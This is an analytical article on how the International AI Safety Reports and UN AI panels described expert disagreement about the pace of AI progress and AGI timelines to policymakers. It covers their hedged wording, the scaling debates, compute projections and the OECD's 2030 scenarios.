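# How international scientific assessments conveyed expert disagreement about AGI timelines to policymakers

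## The assessments and the question they had to answer

Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have appointed groups of experts to review research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and explain it to officials. Many of the officials' questions depended on how soon AI might match people at most mental work, and the experts disagreed about this. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed. It recorded that some experts thought dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks, or society losing control over AI, were decades away, while others thought AI could do harm on the scale of a whole society within a few years.

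The expected timing of AGI affects what is worth doing now. A ministry that expects decades of warning can wait for better evidence with little risk. One that expects only a few years may have to start at once, since passing a law or training people to test AI systems can itself take years. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. To weigh these risks, an official needs some belief about how fast AI will advance.

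### General-purpose AI and AGI

Bengio's reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as ChatGPT, rather than a program that only plays chess. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a potential future system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, including planning, reasoning, memory, learning and problem solving. General-purpose AI is a much less demanding category and already exists. AGI has no universally agreed definition, though several companies have said publicly that they aim to build it.

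A finding about how quickly general-purpose AI is improving does not give a date for AGI. To estimate one, readers must decide for themselves what counts as human-level and how far today's systems are from it, and experts disagree on both. Bengio was more direct when writing under his own name. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the interim report, he urged societies to act soon, "given the uncertain timeline to human-level AI systems".

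An AGI timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive. It is most useful stated as probabilities for different dates, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. A single year doesn't show how uncertain the person is. Two people may both answer "2045" when one is nearly certain of it and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2100.

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review existing research for governments without recommending policy. Assessments often use hedged language, wording that limits commitment to a claim, such as "possible", "could" or "some experts think". Hedging is often the honest choice when evidence is thin, but these words don't correspond to specific probabilities. One official may reasonably read "possible" as a 2% chance and another as 40%.

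### Three meanings of "uncertain"

When an assessment describes the future of AI as uncertain, it may be reporting one expert's doubt, disagreement between experts, or ignorance that all of them share. To see the difference, suppose an official asks ten experts for the probability of AGI by 2040.

- All ten answer 50%. They agree with one another, and each of them is unsure.
- Five answer 95% and five answer 5%. Hardly anyone is unsure, and the two camps contradict each other.
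- All ten decline to answer, because nobody has a forecasting method with a track record on questions like this.

The average answer is 50% in both of the first two cases, so the summary "experts are uncertain whether AGI will arrive by 2040" fits either. The overall uncertainty is also the same, as measured by the variance of a yes-or-no event, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. When all ten experts say 50%, the whole 0.25 comes from each expert's own uncertainty. When they split into camps, only about 0.05 comes from the experts' own uncertainty, and about 0.20, roughly four fifths of the total, comes from the difference between the camps' answers.

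An official should respond differently in each case. If every expert is privately unsure, consulting another will probably not help, and it is sensible to plan for both outcomes. If the experts have split into camps, it is worth asking what they disagree about and what evidence would settle it, though an official can also pick whichever camp suits them. If nobody has a reliable method, paying for better measurement may be more useful than another survey of opinion.

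The 2024 interim report by Bengio and his contributors mixes three meanings of uncertainty within a few lines: an individual expert's doubt, disagreement among experts, and shared ignorance. Its phrase "considerable uncertainty" about the rate of progress could mean any of the three. The report then describes disagreement, contrasting experts who expected a slowdown with experts who thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. It also finds no consensus on how to predict progress, which comes close to shared ignorance. Readers cannot learn from these lines how sure any individual expert was.

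### Who asked for the assessments, and for whom

The main series began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the commission. Bengio was to summarise the best existing research on "frontier AI", the most capable general models of the day, without producing new research or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The governments still wanted the result to inform policy at home and abroad. The commission did not include giving a date or probability for AGI. Timing came in indirectly, because reviewing the risks of a fast-changing technology requires some view of what it will do next.

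The model for the AI assessment was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its members are governments. Scientists, most of them unpaid, review published climate research for those governments, do no new research, and use a fixed vocabulary for probability and confidence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted the same kind of authority for AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said the idea was inspired by how governments had set up the IPCC "to reach international science consensus". The model fit awkwardly from the start, because IPCC scientists spend years on each assessment of a mature science, while Bengio's first team had about six months. The IPCC format is also known for stating agreement, but much of what the team had to report was disagreement. Its members declared in the interim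 report that they continued to disagree "on several questions, minor and major".

Each edition of the series was written first for a summit: the interim report for Seoul, the first full report for Paris, and the second for India's AI Impact Summit. In the first Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that they would issue shorter reports between the yearly editions because the field could now change significantly within months or even weeks. The first Key Update covers capabilities. The second covers risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), so it has less bearing on timelines.

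The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and added more specific scenarios and forecasts. In 2024 and 2025, an official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, whose nominees comment on drafts. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries but none from the United States, which has more of the leading AI companies under its jurisdiction than any other country. Researchers at American universities still wrote for the report and advised on it.

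The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) worked separately and had a different kind of task. *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* describes that task as analysis and recommendations for international governance, so strictly speaking the body's reports are not scientific assessments. They are relevant here because the Bletchley commission was meant to feed into the body's work and because, as Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes, one of the body's recommendations led to a permanent scientific panel.

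That panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel). In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), member states asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and excluded military AI from its remit. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Its preliminary report covered seven domains, from the trajectory of AI science to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which the panel restated the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms as Bengio. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

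| Date | Document or body | Issued or created by | People | Task and first audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to September 2024 | UN Advisory Body (reports in December 2023 and September 2024) | United Nations | 39 members from 33 countries | Analysis and governance recommendations, for national and international debate |
| November 2023 | Commission for a "State of the Science" report | UK government | A chair, academic writers and a panel of government nominees | Synthesis of research without recommendations, for policymakers |
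| May 2024 | Interim report | Bengio | 75 experts | The Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First International AI Safety Report | Bengio | 96 experts | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| August 2025 | UN Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 members, serving three years | One report a year, for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| October and November 2025 | Two Key Updates | Bengio and colleagues | Drawn from the same series of over 100 experts | Policymakers, researchers and the public |
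| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues | Over 100 experts | India's AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | Preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel | United Nations | The panel's 40 members | The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva, and all member states |

These documents are not independent, because Bengio chaired every edition of the International AI Safety Report and also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Similar descriptions of the future in the two series are therefore weaker evidence of worldwide scientific agreement than they would be if unconnected groups had written them.

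### Two hypotheses about the effect on officials

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, could not tell governments what to do. Its account of the future could have an effect only through what officials came to believe, so its wording mattered a great deal. There are two plausible accounts of how cautious wording affected those beliefs.

On the "moved" hypothesis, hedged language made near-term AGI a respectable possibility. An official who considered the idea science fiction could easily have dismissed a technology company's confident prediction as salesmanship. It would have been harder to dismiss a sober document, written with help from their own government's nominee, in which some experts consider extremely rapid progress likely. The official could stop treating the idea as absurd without accepting the forecast.

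On the "muted" hypothesis, the same sentence changed nothing, because officials could quote it in support of whatever they already believed. An official who expected slow progress found experts who agreed, and so did an official who expected AGI within five years. A wide range of opinion also gives officials a reason to delay a decision until the experts agree.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how both could be true of different readers. It multiplies a person's old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an official gives near-term AGI a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and assumes that no serious scientist believes in it, then learns that many do. If the official judges this five times as likely in a world where AGI is near as in one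 where it is not, the odds become 5 to 49, or about 9%. For an official who already knew that the experts were split, the ratio is 1 and the belief does not change. So if hedged wording changed anyone's beliefs, it should have done so mainly among officials who had not known that experts disagreed.

The "moved" account predicts that officials who had dismissed near-term AGI would begin to give it weight after a report came out, and would cite the report as their reason. Governments would adopt plans that make sense only if AGI might arrive soon. In experiments, sceptical readers shown a hedged forecast would raise their estimates more than similar readers who saw none. The "muted" account predicts that officials on opposite sides would quote the same edition to support what they already thought, that their stated expectations would not change from one edition to the next, and that ministers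 would give expert disagreement as a reason to wait. In experiments, readers of hedged text would still disagree about as much as before, while readers given explicit probabilities would change their estimates.

Establishing muting requires both an absence of change and some sign that the official read the document or had a briefing on it, because an official who never opened the document would not change either.

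It is also hard to attribute a change in officials' views to a report. Bengio's team stopped writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced o3, whose test results were striking enough that Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. An official who revised a timeline that winter may have been reacting to the model. Other officials were already alarmed. Sunak spoke of "losing control of AI completely" at Bletchley, six months before Bengio's team published anything, so later alarm on his part could not count as an effect of their work.

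## What the May 2024 interim report said about the pace of progress

Bengio's team published the interim report on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Its main discussion of future progress is in section 2.4, "Capability progress in coming years", and a shorter version is in the executive summary, the part a busy official was most likely to read. Both passages contain the same sentence, which states that experts "variously support the possibility" of general-purpose AI advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Neither passage indicates how many experts held each view, how probable those experts thought it was, or what dates they had in mind.

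### What the wording allowed

An expert can support a possibility without thinking it likely. Someone who thinks rapid progress 60% likely, slow progress 35% likely and extremely rapid progress 5% likely could support all three. The sentence would therefore be true even if every expert had the same forecast, and readers know that experts disagree only because the writers say so just before it. The three speeds are also undefined. An earlier section describes recent progress as rapid, which gives some idea of the middle option, but section 2.4 has no rate or threshold for "extremely rapid".

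The highlights at the start of Bengio's executive summary give a more definite version. According to them, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". They omit the middle option, that progress continues at its recent fast pace. The two views also require very different levels of confidence. An expert has to be quite confident to call a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, but an expert who gives extremely rapid progress a 5% chance already thinks it possible, and might well expect a slowdown too.

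This wording could mislead readers in either direction. It makes sceptics seem more certain than the other group, some of whom may only be declining to rule out extremely rapid progress. But including such people may also make that group look larger than it would if it were limited to those who thought extremely rapid progress likely. The text doesn't show which effect is larger.

The interim report was more specific about expert agreement on current AI capabilities than on future progress. It said most experts agreed that existing systems could write short computer programs but could not reliably avoid false statements. It also reported a general consensus that AI fell short of human-level reasoning. On future progress, it referred only to "some" and "other" experts, which might mean that neither side had a clear majority or that nobody had counted how many experts held each view.

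### Scaling or breakthroughs

Bengio's team was much clearer about what the experts disagreed on. AI companies had made most of their recent gains by "scaling", which means training models with more data and computing power. The experts disagreed about whether more scaling, along with refinements to existing methods, would be enough for rapid progress, or whether AI needed ideas that nobody yet had.

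Much of this dispute is about how to interpret the same test results. Early systems did badly on MATH, a set of mathematical problems. Two years after the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 42.5%, and other researchers then found ways of using GPT-4 that raised the score to 84.3%, close to that of expert human testers. Some researchers took results like these as evidence of real gains in understanding and reasoning. They thought a lot more compute, "and perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", could produce systems at or above a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

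Their case draws on "scaling laws", measured relationships in which a model's ability to predict the next word or fragment of text improves regularly as its size, data and compute grow. Bengio's team cautioned that these are observations, with no mathematical guarantee that they will continue beyond the range researchers have tested. The laws also predict average performance better than particular skills. For example, only models above a certain size could add large numbers accurately when told to work step by step. Researchers disagreed about whether such skills really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. So even if the scaling laws continue to hold, researchers could not use them to work out when AI would reach human level.

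The sceptics argued that deep learning, the method behind all of these systems, lacks essential parts of intelligence, including causal reasoning (working out what causes what), common sense, forming abstract ideas from a few examples, and flexible "world models" that let a system predict the consequences of events. In their view, scaling alone would not supply these. Bengio's team described one failure in which a model that has learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" will not automatically be able to answer who the ninth chancellor was. High test scores can also come from memorised patterns, and some developers had accidentally trained models on the test answers.

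If the sceptics were right, human-level AI would require a major breakthrough. The interim report noted that breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, and that companies with equipment and habits suited to existing methods might be slow to adopt a new one, so this "could take many years". That phrase is the closest section 2.4 comes to a timeline. The conclusion is rather one-sided, since an unpredictable breakthrough could also come next year.

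Bengio's team then wrote that the opposing views were "not necessarily incompatible". Current systems reasoned worse than most people, but each generation was better than the last. Researchers were also trying to give existing models slow, deliberate reasoning and the ability to act independently. If they succeeded, the sceptics would have been right that the systems of 2024 lacked something important, and the believers in scaling right that those systems could acquire it.

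This is a sensible point, and it makes part of the dispute look like a matter of degree. One side allowed for "moderate" innovations, the other thought "significant" ones were needed, and nobody had defined the boundary between them. A real disagreement remains with the sceptics who thought the missing parts lay outside deep learning. The passage also doesn't help much with timing, because two experts could both accept it and still have timelines that differ by decades.

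The interim report cites uneven evidence for the two positions. It cites one paper for the claim that scaling could lead to human-level AI, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Bengio was the paper's first author. Its last author, Sören Mindermann, was the interim report's scientific coordinator, and four others (Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) were senior advisers to the report. The report cites several works for the sceptical position, by the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Judea Pearl and Yann LeCun. LeCun's article dates from 2018, two years before the large language model GPT-3. The most recent of Mitchell's cited papers are from 2023, and one of them tests GPT-4.

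Bengio was therefore describing an argument in which he had taken a side. The account isn't obviously unfair, since the sceptics got more space and more references. But "some AI researchers" is an odd way to refer to the chair and several of his colleagues, and an official would have had to look up the reference to learn who they were.

### Whether companies could keep scaling

Suppose that scaling does work. Companies still have to find the money, data, electricity and chips to continue it, and Bengio's team treated this as a separate debate:

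- Large technology companies had enough cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Going further would be harder to finance.
- High-quality text on the internet might become scarce, and some researchers thought this could slow scaling by 2030. Developers could reuse what they had, since training on the same text four times was worth roughly as much as having four times the text. They could also use images, video, computer code or text written by AI, though AI-written text might not improve models as much.
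- AI would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, about as much as Austria or Finland uses. One company had bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough to train a model with around 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Continuing at the same pace for more than a few years would take more.
- A new chip factory takes three to five years to build. Individual chips might also improve more slowly as transistors approach their physical limits, but this would have only a limited effect because most of the growth in compute had come from using more chips.

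Better algorithms could make up for some shortages. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Developers could also improve a model cheaply after its main training, for example by teaching it to use software tools. Many of these techniques raised scores on a particular test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and a few by more than a twentyfold increase would have. AI systems had begun to help with AI research, mainly by writing code, which made future progress in algorithms harder to predict.

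For an official, these may be the report's most useful pages on timing, although they take some work to interpret. Bengio's team estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and that the large companies had enough cash to increase it a hundredfold to a thousandfold. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years and a thousandfold increase about five, so the cash would have lasted until some time between 2027 and 2029. This calculation is rough, and a shortage of power or chips could have stopped the companies earlier, but it suggests that the trend could have continued for several more years, which the report never quite said.

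### Numbers for compute but not for capability

The executive summary gives numbers for the inputs to AI. Alongside the fourfold growth in compute, Bengio's team estimated that training datasets were growing by 2.5 times a year and that algorithms were becoming 1.5 to 3 times more efficient. If recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models published in 2023. Three years of fourfold growth comes to 64 times, which is within that range. Training methods would also use this compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the two ranges gives the equivalent of 120 to 2,000 times as much compute.

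This projection has a range and a date, unlike the preceding paragraph about slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The difference was justified, because researchers could measure past growth in compute and extrapolate from it but had no agreed method for predicting how capable the resulting systems would be. Without such a method, the figure doesn't mean much. Someone who believed in scaling would expect 2,000 times as much effective compute to bring AI much closer to human level, while a sceptic would expect a more fluent system with the same basic defects. Officials who judged whether the figure was alarming were therefore taking a side in this dispute, perhaps without realising it.

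The interim report attributed the optimistic view of scaling partly to companies, which it described as "betting" on it. Bengio had kept company representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, so the companies did not explain their view in the report themselves.

Section 2.4 of the interim report does say that scaling and better algorithms together are likely to bring further advances, so even the slow scenario included some progress. An earlier section mentions that recent progress had often exceeded experts' expectations on some measures. This suggests that forecasters had tended to be too cautious, at least on those measures. Section 2.4 does not repeat the point, although it could have helped readers decide how much weight to give each side.

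### Human-level AI without the term "AGI"

The interim report rarely uses the term "AGI". Bengio's team used it once in the introduction, to warn readers not to confuse it with general-purpose AI, and again in the glossary to define it. The term also appears in the titles of works in the reference list, such as Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), but not in the executive summary, section 2.4, the section on loss of control or the conclusion.

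The idea occurs much more often than the term, in slightly different forms:

| Place in the interim report | Description of the future system |
|---|---|
| Glossary entry for AGI | Equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks |
| Section 2.4, on scaling | Performs at a broadly human level or beyond on most cognitive tasks |
| Labour markets | Matches or surpasses human experts in almost any cognitive task |
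| Loss of control | "Sufficiently advanced" AI agents |
| Human oversight of AI | Surpasses human experts across many or all domains |

Doing most cognitive tasks about as well as an ordinary person is much easier than doing almost all of them as well as an expert, and one researcher could reasonably expect the two to arrive many years apart. Some of the disagreement about human-level AI may therefore have been about what the term means, and readers can't tell from the text how much of it was.

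Avoiding the term "AGI" had advantages. Companies used it for their own goals, so it might have made the discussion sound like a response to their publicity. Plain descriptions of what a system can do are also easier to test. But an official who had heard that companies were trying to build AGI would have learned from the introduction that the report was not about AGI. Yet section 2.4, fourteen pages later, discusses whether scaling could produce something very close to it.

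Only the labour market section gives much indication of what "extremely rapid" means. Bengio's team found "some support" there for the possibility of extremely rapid advances, "including the possibility" of AI matching human experts in almost any cognitive task. Anyone who read only the executive summary could have taken "extremely rapid progress" to mean that chatbots would improve quickly.

### Loss of control, jobs and the conclusion

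"Loss of control" refers to possible futures in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once it is clear they are causing harm. Bengio's team found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this. Some experts thought it implausible with future systems, others thought it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This passage describes disagreement better than the one on progress does, because it includes people who worry about an outcome without expecting it, but it also gives no numbers.

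The interim report said that if the risk turned out to be large, dealing with it might take fundamental advances in safety research, and that it was unclear whether those would need many years of preparation. A government would want to compare how long the research would take with how long it would be before dangerous systems existed, but the report gave neither figure. It said one of the key questions was whether sufficiently capable AI agents would arrive "in the medium-term", but did not say how many years that meant.

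Bengio's team did write that a subset of researchers now believed such agents could come sooner than previously thought. They cited three sources: the 2023 paper that Bengio led, his written statement to a US Senate forum, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They gave no figures from the survey.

The same section gives a possible reason when it says that expert opinion can provide guidance but "cannot replace research". This is a good argument against treating a survey as proof, but a weaker one for leaving out the figures, because "some experts" also describes opinion, only more vaguely. Elsewhere the report lists forecasting as a way to assess risk, along with Delphi studies, which combine the forecasts of a group of experts. The report contains no poll of its 75 contributors, who would have been a convenient group to survey,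 though not a representative one.

The interim report was more informative about jobs than about the pace of AI progress. It said that many economists expected modest effects on the wider economy over the next decade, while some expected substantial effects within five to ten years. Economists considered a dramatic collapse in the demand for human labour "relatively fringe". These descriptions are imprecise, but an official can learn from them roughly which opinion was more common and what period it covered. The report also noted that the economic forecasts were uncertain partly because nobody knew how fast AI would advance, but it gave no time frame for the dispute about AI progress.

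One suggestion would apply whether progress turned out to be slow or rapid. It was to have AI developers present a "safety case", as developers in some other industries must. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product's risks are below a regulator's limit. The interim report noted that this argument is easier to make for less capable AI systems, which often pose less risk, so the demands on developers would rise with the capability of their systems.

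The conclusion calls the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain" and finds no consensus about how likely the worst risks are or when they might occur. Since progress might continue to be rapid, Bengio's team argued, the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. That principle holds that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protecting against it. The argument comes close to policy advice, which the report was not supposed to give. It also singles out the fast scenario by treating the mere possibility of rapid progress as a reason to act. The Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel recorded an objection at the back of the report that its general tone was too negative.

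### What "some experts" leaves out

An example with invented figures shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose every sceptic gives human-level AI by 2030 a 5% chance and every believer gives it 50%. If s is the share of experts who are sceptics, the average forecast is 5% × s + 50% × (1 − s).

| Sceptics | Believers | Average chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of experts | 10% of experts | 9.5% |
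| 50% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 45.5% |

The interim report's sentence fits every row, because in each case some experts expect slow progress and others think very rapid progress is possible or likely. But the right decision could differ from row to row. For example, a government might be able to spend £1 billion on preparations that would prevent £5 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived by 2030, and would otherwise be wasted. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of arrival by then is above 20%. A government that relied on the average would spend the money in every case except the one where nine experts in ten are sceptics.

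Knowing the share of experts in each group would not be enough. Suppose the experts are still evenly divided and the sceptics still say 5%, but the believers' "possible or likely" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. The average then ranges from 7.5% to 47.5%, slightly wider than before. A plain average isn't necessarily the best summary, because it treats every expert as equally good at forecasting. An official might have reasons to trust one group more, but would still need to know that group's forecast.

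Short summaries of the interim report gave even less information. The UK government's web page for the report listed among its main points that experts disagreed about the pace of progress, "variously supporting the possibility of slow, rapid, or extremely rapid progress". Chinasa Okolo, a member of the report's writing group, used the same words in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024), a summary published that September by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Both summaries mentioned a debate over whether AI had made progress on causal reasoning, but neither connected it to the disagreement about pace or included the projections for compute.

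## How the 2025 and 2026 editions described future progress

Bengio's team published its first full edition in January 2025, eight months after the interim report, and kept the same central sentence on the pace of AI progress. According to its executive summary, experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The summary again does not give the share of experts who support each possibility, the probability of each, or the rate of progress each would involve.

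Bengio and the other writers did change the key findings at the front, replacing the lopsided contrast between two groups of experts with a statement that advances in the coming months and years "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". The new statement describes the future rather than experts' opinions, so an official who read only the key findings would have learned that nobody could rule out a slow or a very fast pace, but not that experts were arguing about it.

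### A more testable dispute

The 2025 executive summary is clearer about what scaling might fail to fix. In 2024, the sceptics' list of missing abilities had included common sense and causal reasoning, which are hard to test. The 2025 summary gave two practical examples that an official could check a year later: AI systems were unreliable at acting in the physical world and at carrying out long tasks on computers.

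The reports also had to cover a second kind of scaling, called "inference scaling". Several companies were now letting a finished model use more computing power on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps or improving its first answer. This blurred the old dispute, because believers in scaling could count it as more scaling and sceptics could count it as one of the new ideas they had said AI needed.

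The projections for training compute now ran to 2030. If trends continued, some models would use about 100 times as much compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Bengio's team added that the pace of AI progress would also depend on non-technical factors, potentially including regulation, but did not discuss how different rules might affect it, even though the report was written for the policymakers who set those rules.

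The introduction defined AGI, as before, to distinguish it from general-purpose AI. The summary comes closest to an AGI timeline when it discusses loss of control. Experts were split three ways on its likelihood, as in 2024, but the question now covered "the next several years" rather than future systems in general. Anyone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control in that time must also expect very capable AI by then. Experts also disagreed about whether the newer risks were decades away or only a few years away, but this is less informative about AGI, because AI could help someone carry out a biological attack long before it matched people at most mental work.

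### The chair's note on o3

The 2025 edition was based only on evidence published before 5 December 2024, so its assessment did not include the early test results that OpenAI announced for its o3 model later that month. The model did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and on some of these tests it outscored many, but not all, human experts.

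Bengio addressed o3 in a two-page "Chair's note" at the front of the report instead of rewriting the forecasts. A rewrite would have attributed a new judgement to 96 contributors who had weighed only the earlier evidence, while leaving o3 out would have given officials a report that was already out of date on the pace of progress. Footnotes refer readers to the note from the finding that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, the passage on scaling, and the discussion of the evidence dilemma.

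In the note, Bengio gave his own judgement of a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. He wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". That sentence omits slow progress, which the report still treated as possible. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the chair. Officials therefore received a collective range from slow to extremely rapid progress, preceded by Bengio's opinion that the latest evidence favoured the faster part of that range.

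Bengio gave two reasons why o3 might matter beyond its scores. First, inference scaling seemed to overcome some earlier limitations. It makes models more expensive to use, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that researchers could lower the cost. Second, AI developers were using AI more in their own work, which might affect the speed of further development. But there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended real-world tasks. An official could have told which way Bengio was leaning but not how far, because the note contains no revised range or probability.

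### The evidence dilemma

Bengio saw o3 as an illustration of the evidence dilemma. The 2025 International AI Safety Report explains why rapid change makes that dilemma worse. Academic cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year, so a university that waited for good evidence before responding would already have had widespread cheating. Preparation is therefore more valuable for risks that can grow quickly.

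Someone who expects slow progress can accept this whole argument and still think the dilemma will rarely arise. How much the dilemma should worry an official depends on how fast AI will progress, which the experts had not settled.

Bengio's team described two kinds of arrangement that might help. In the first, a company or government commits to particular safeguards if a warning sign appears. In the second, a developer must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Without evidence either way, the first triggers no safeguards, while the second delays the release.

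By 2026 the dilemma had become central to the report. Bengio and colleagues described helping policymakers with it as the aim of their work, and used it to justify concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI, where scientific understanding was thinnest. They also described the two sides of the choice differently:

- In the 2025 key findings, early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might "even make mitigation impossible".
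- In the 2026 introduction, early measures might be "ineffective or even harmful", while waiting could leave societies "vulnerable to potential risks".

The 2026 edition describes acting early less favorably, and waiting more favorably, than the 2025 edition does, even though AI became much more capable between the two. The difference is smaller in the 2026 executive summary, which warns of "potentially serious negative impacts" from waiting.

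### What the Key Updates changed

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues issued the first Key Update to the yearly report because they considered the changes since January especially significant. Developers had trained "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, by rewarding them for correct solutions. Several AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by solving five of its six problems. The best models could also fix over 60% of the software problems in a widely used test, up from about 40% in late 2024 and almost none at the start of 2024.

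These results are directly relevant to the January dispute about long computer tasks. Researchers measure the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and find the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, that length rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours for leading systems within about a year, which is nearly three doublings.

The sceptics also had new evidence. One study found that reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity, even when they had enough computing power. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Bengio and colleagues left open whether such flaws would limit the models' practical use, and whether or when new techniques would remove them.

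Neither the highlights nor the introduction of the first Key Update revises the January range for future progress. They describe what AI systems had become able to do without saying what that implied. The capabilities chapter mentions preliminary signs that other fields might be following exponential trends similar to the one in software, but this is an observation about the past. The second Key Update, published in November, covers safeguards. In its foreword, Bengio and colleagues report better techniques for training and monitoring models, but say it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Officials need this information to judge how much preparation remains, but it does not help them estimate how long they have to prepare.

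### Four scenarios for 2030

The February 2026 edition made a bigger change by adding scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The scenarios came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, and the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events and surveys them about the future.

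In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Bottlenecks in data or energy might slow progress, and AI might speed it up by contributing to AI research. The chapter on future capabilities divides this range into the OECD's four scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) explains how the OECD constructed them.

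| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could happen | Software task AI completes half the time | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Existing methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Bigger models bring smaller gains, and investors become more cautious | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
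| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that needs only general direction | Scaling continues, and developers overcome many current weaknesses, such as poor memory | 24 days | The steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, like a human remote worker | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own help with research combine | Over a month | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

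The task lengths extend a trend in software engineering. The length of task that AI could complete half the time was 137 minutes and had been doubling about every seven months. For the stalled scenario, Hobbs and colleagues allowed one more doubling. For slower progress, they made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before. For continued progress, they kept the doubling time at seven months, and for acceleration, they made each doubling 10% faster than the last.

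In this model, the date at which AI matches people depends heavily on the 10% assumption, a number that nobody has measured. The doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then about 5.7, so their total never exceeds 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, however many there are. The formula therefore predicts tasks of infinite length in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how changing it moves the date. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, the scenario arrives in 2027. With 3% it arrives in 2034, and with no speeding up, in 2037.

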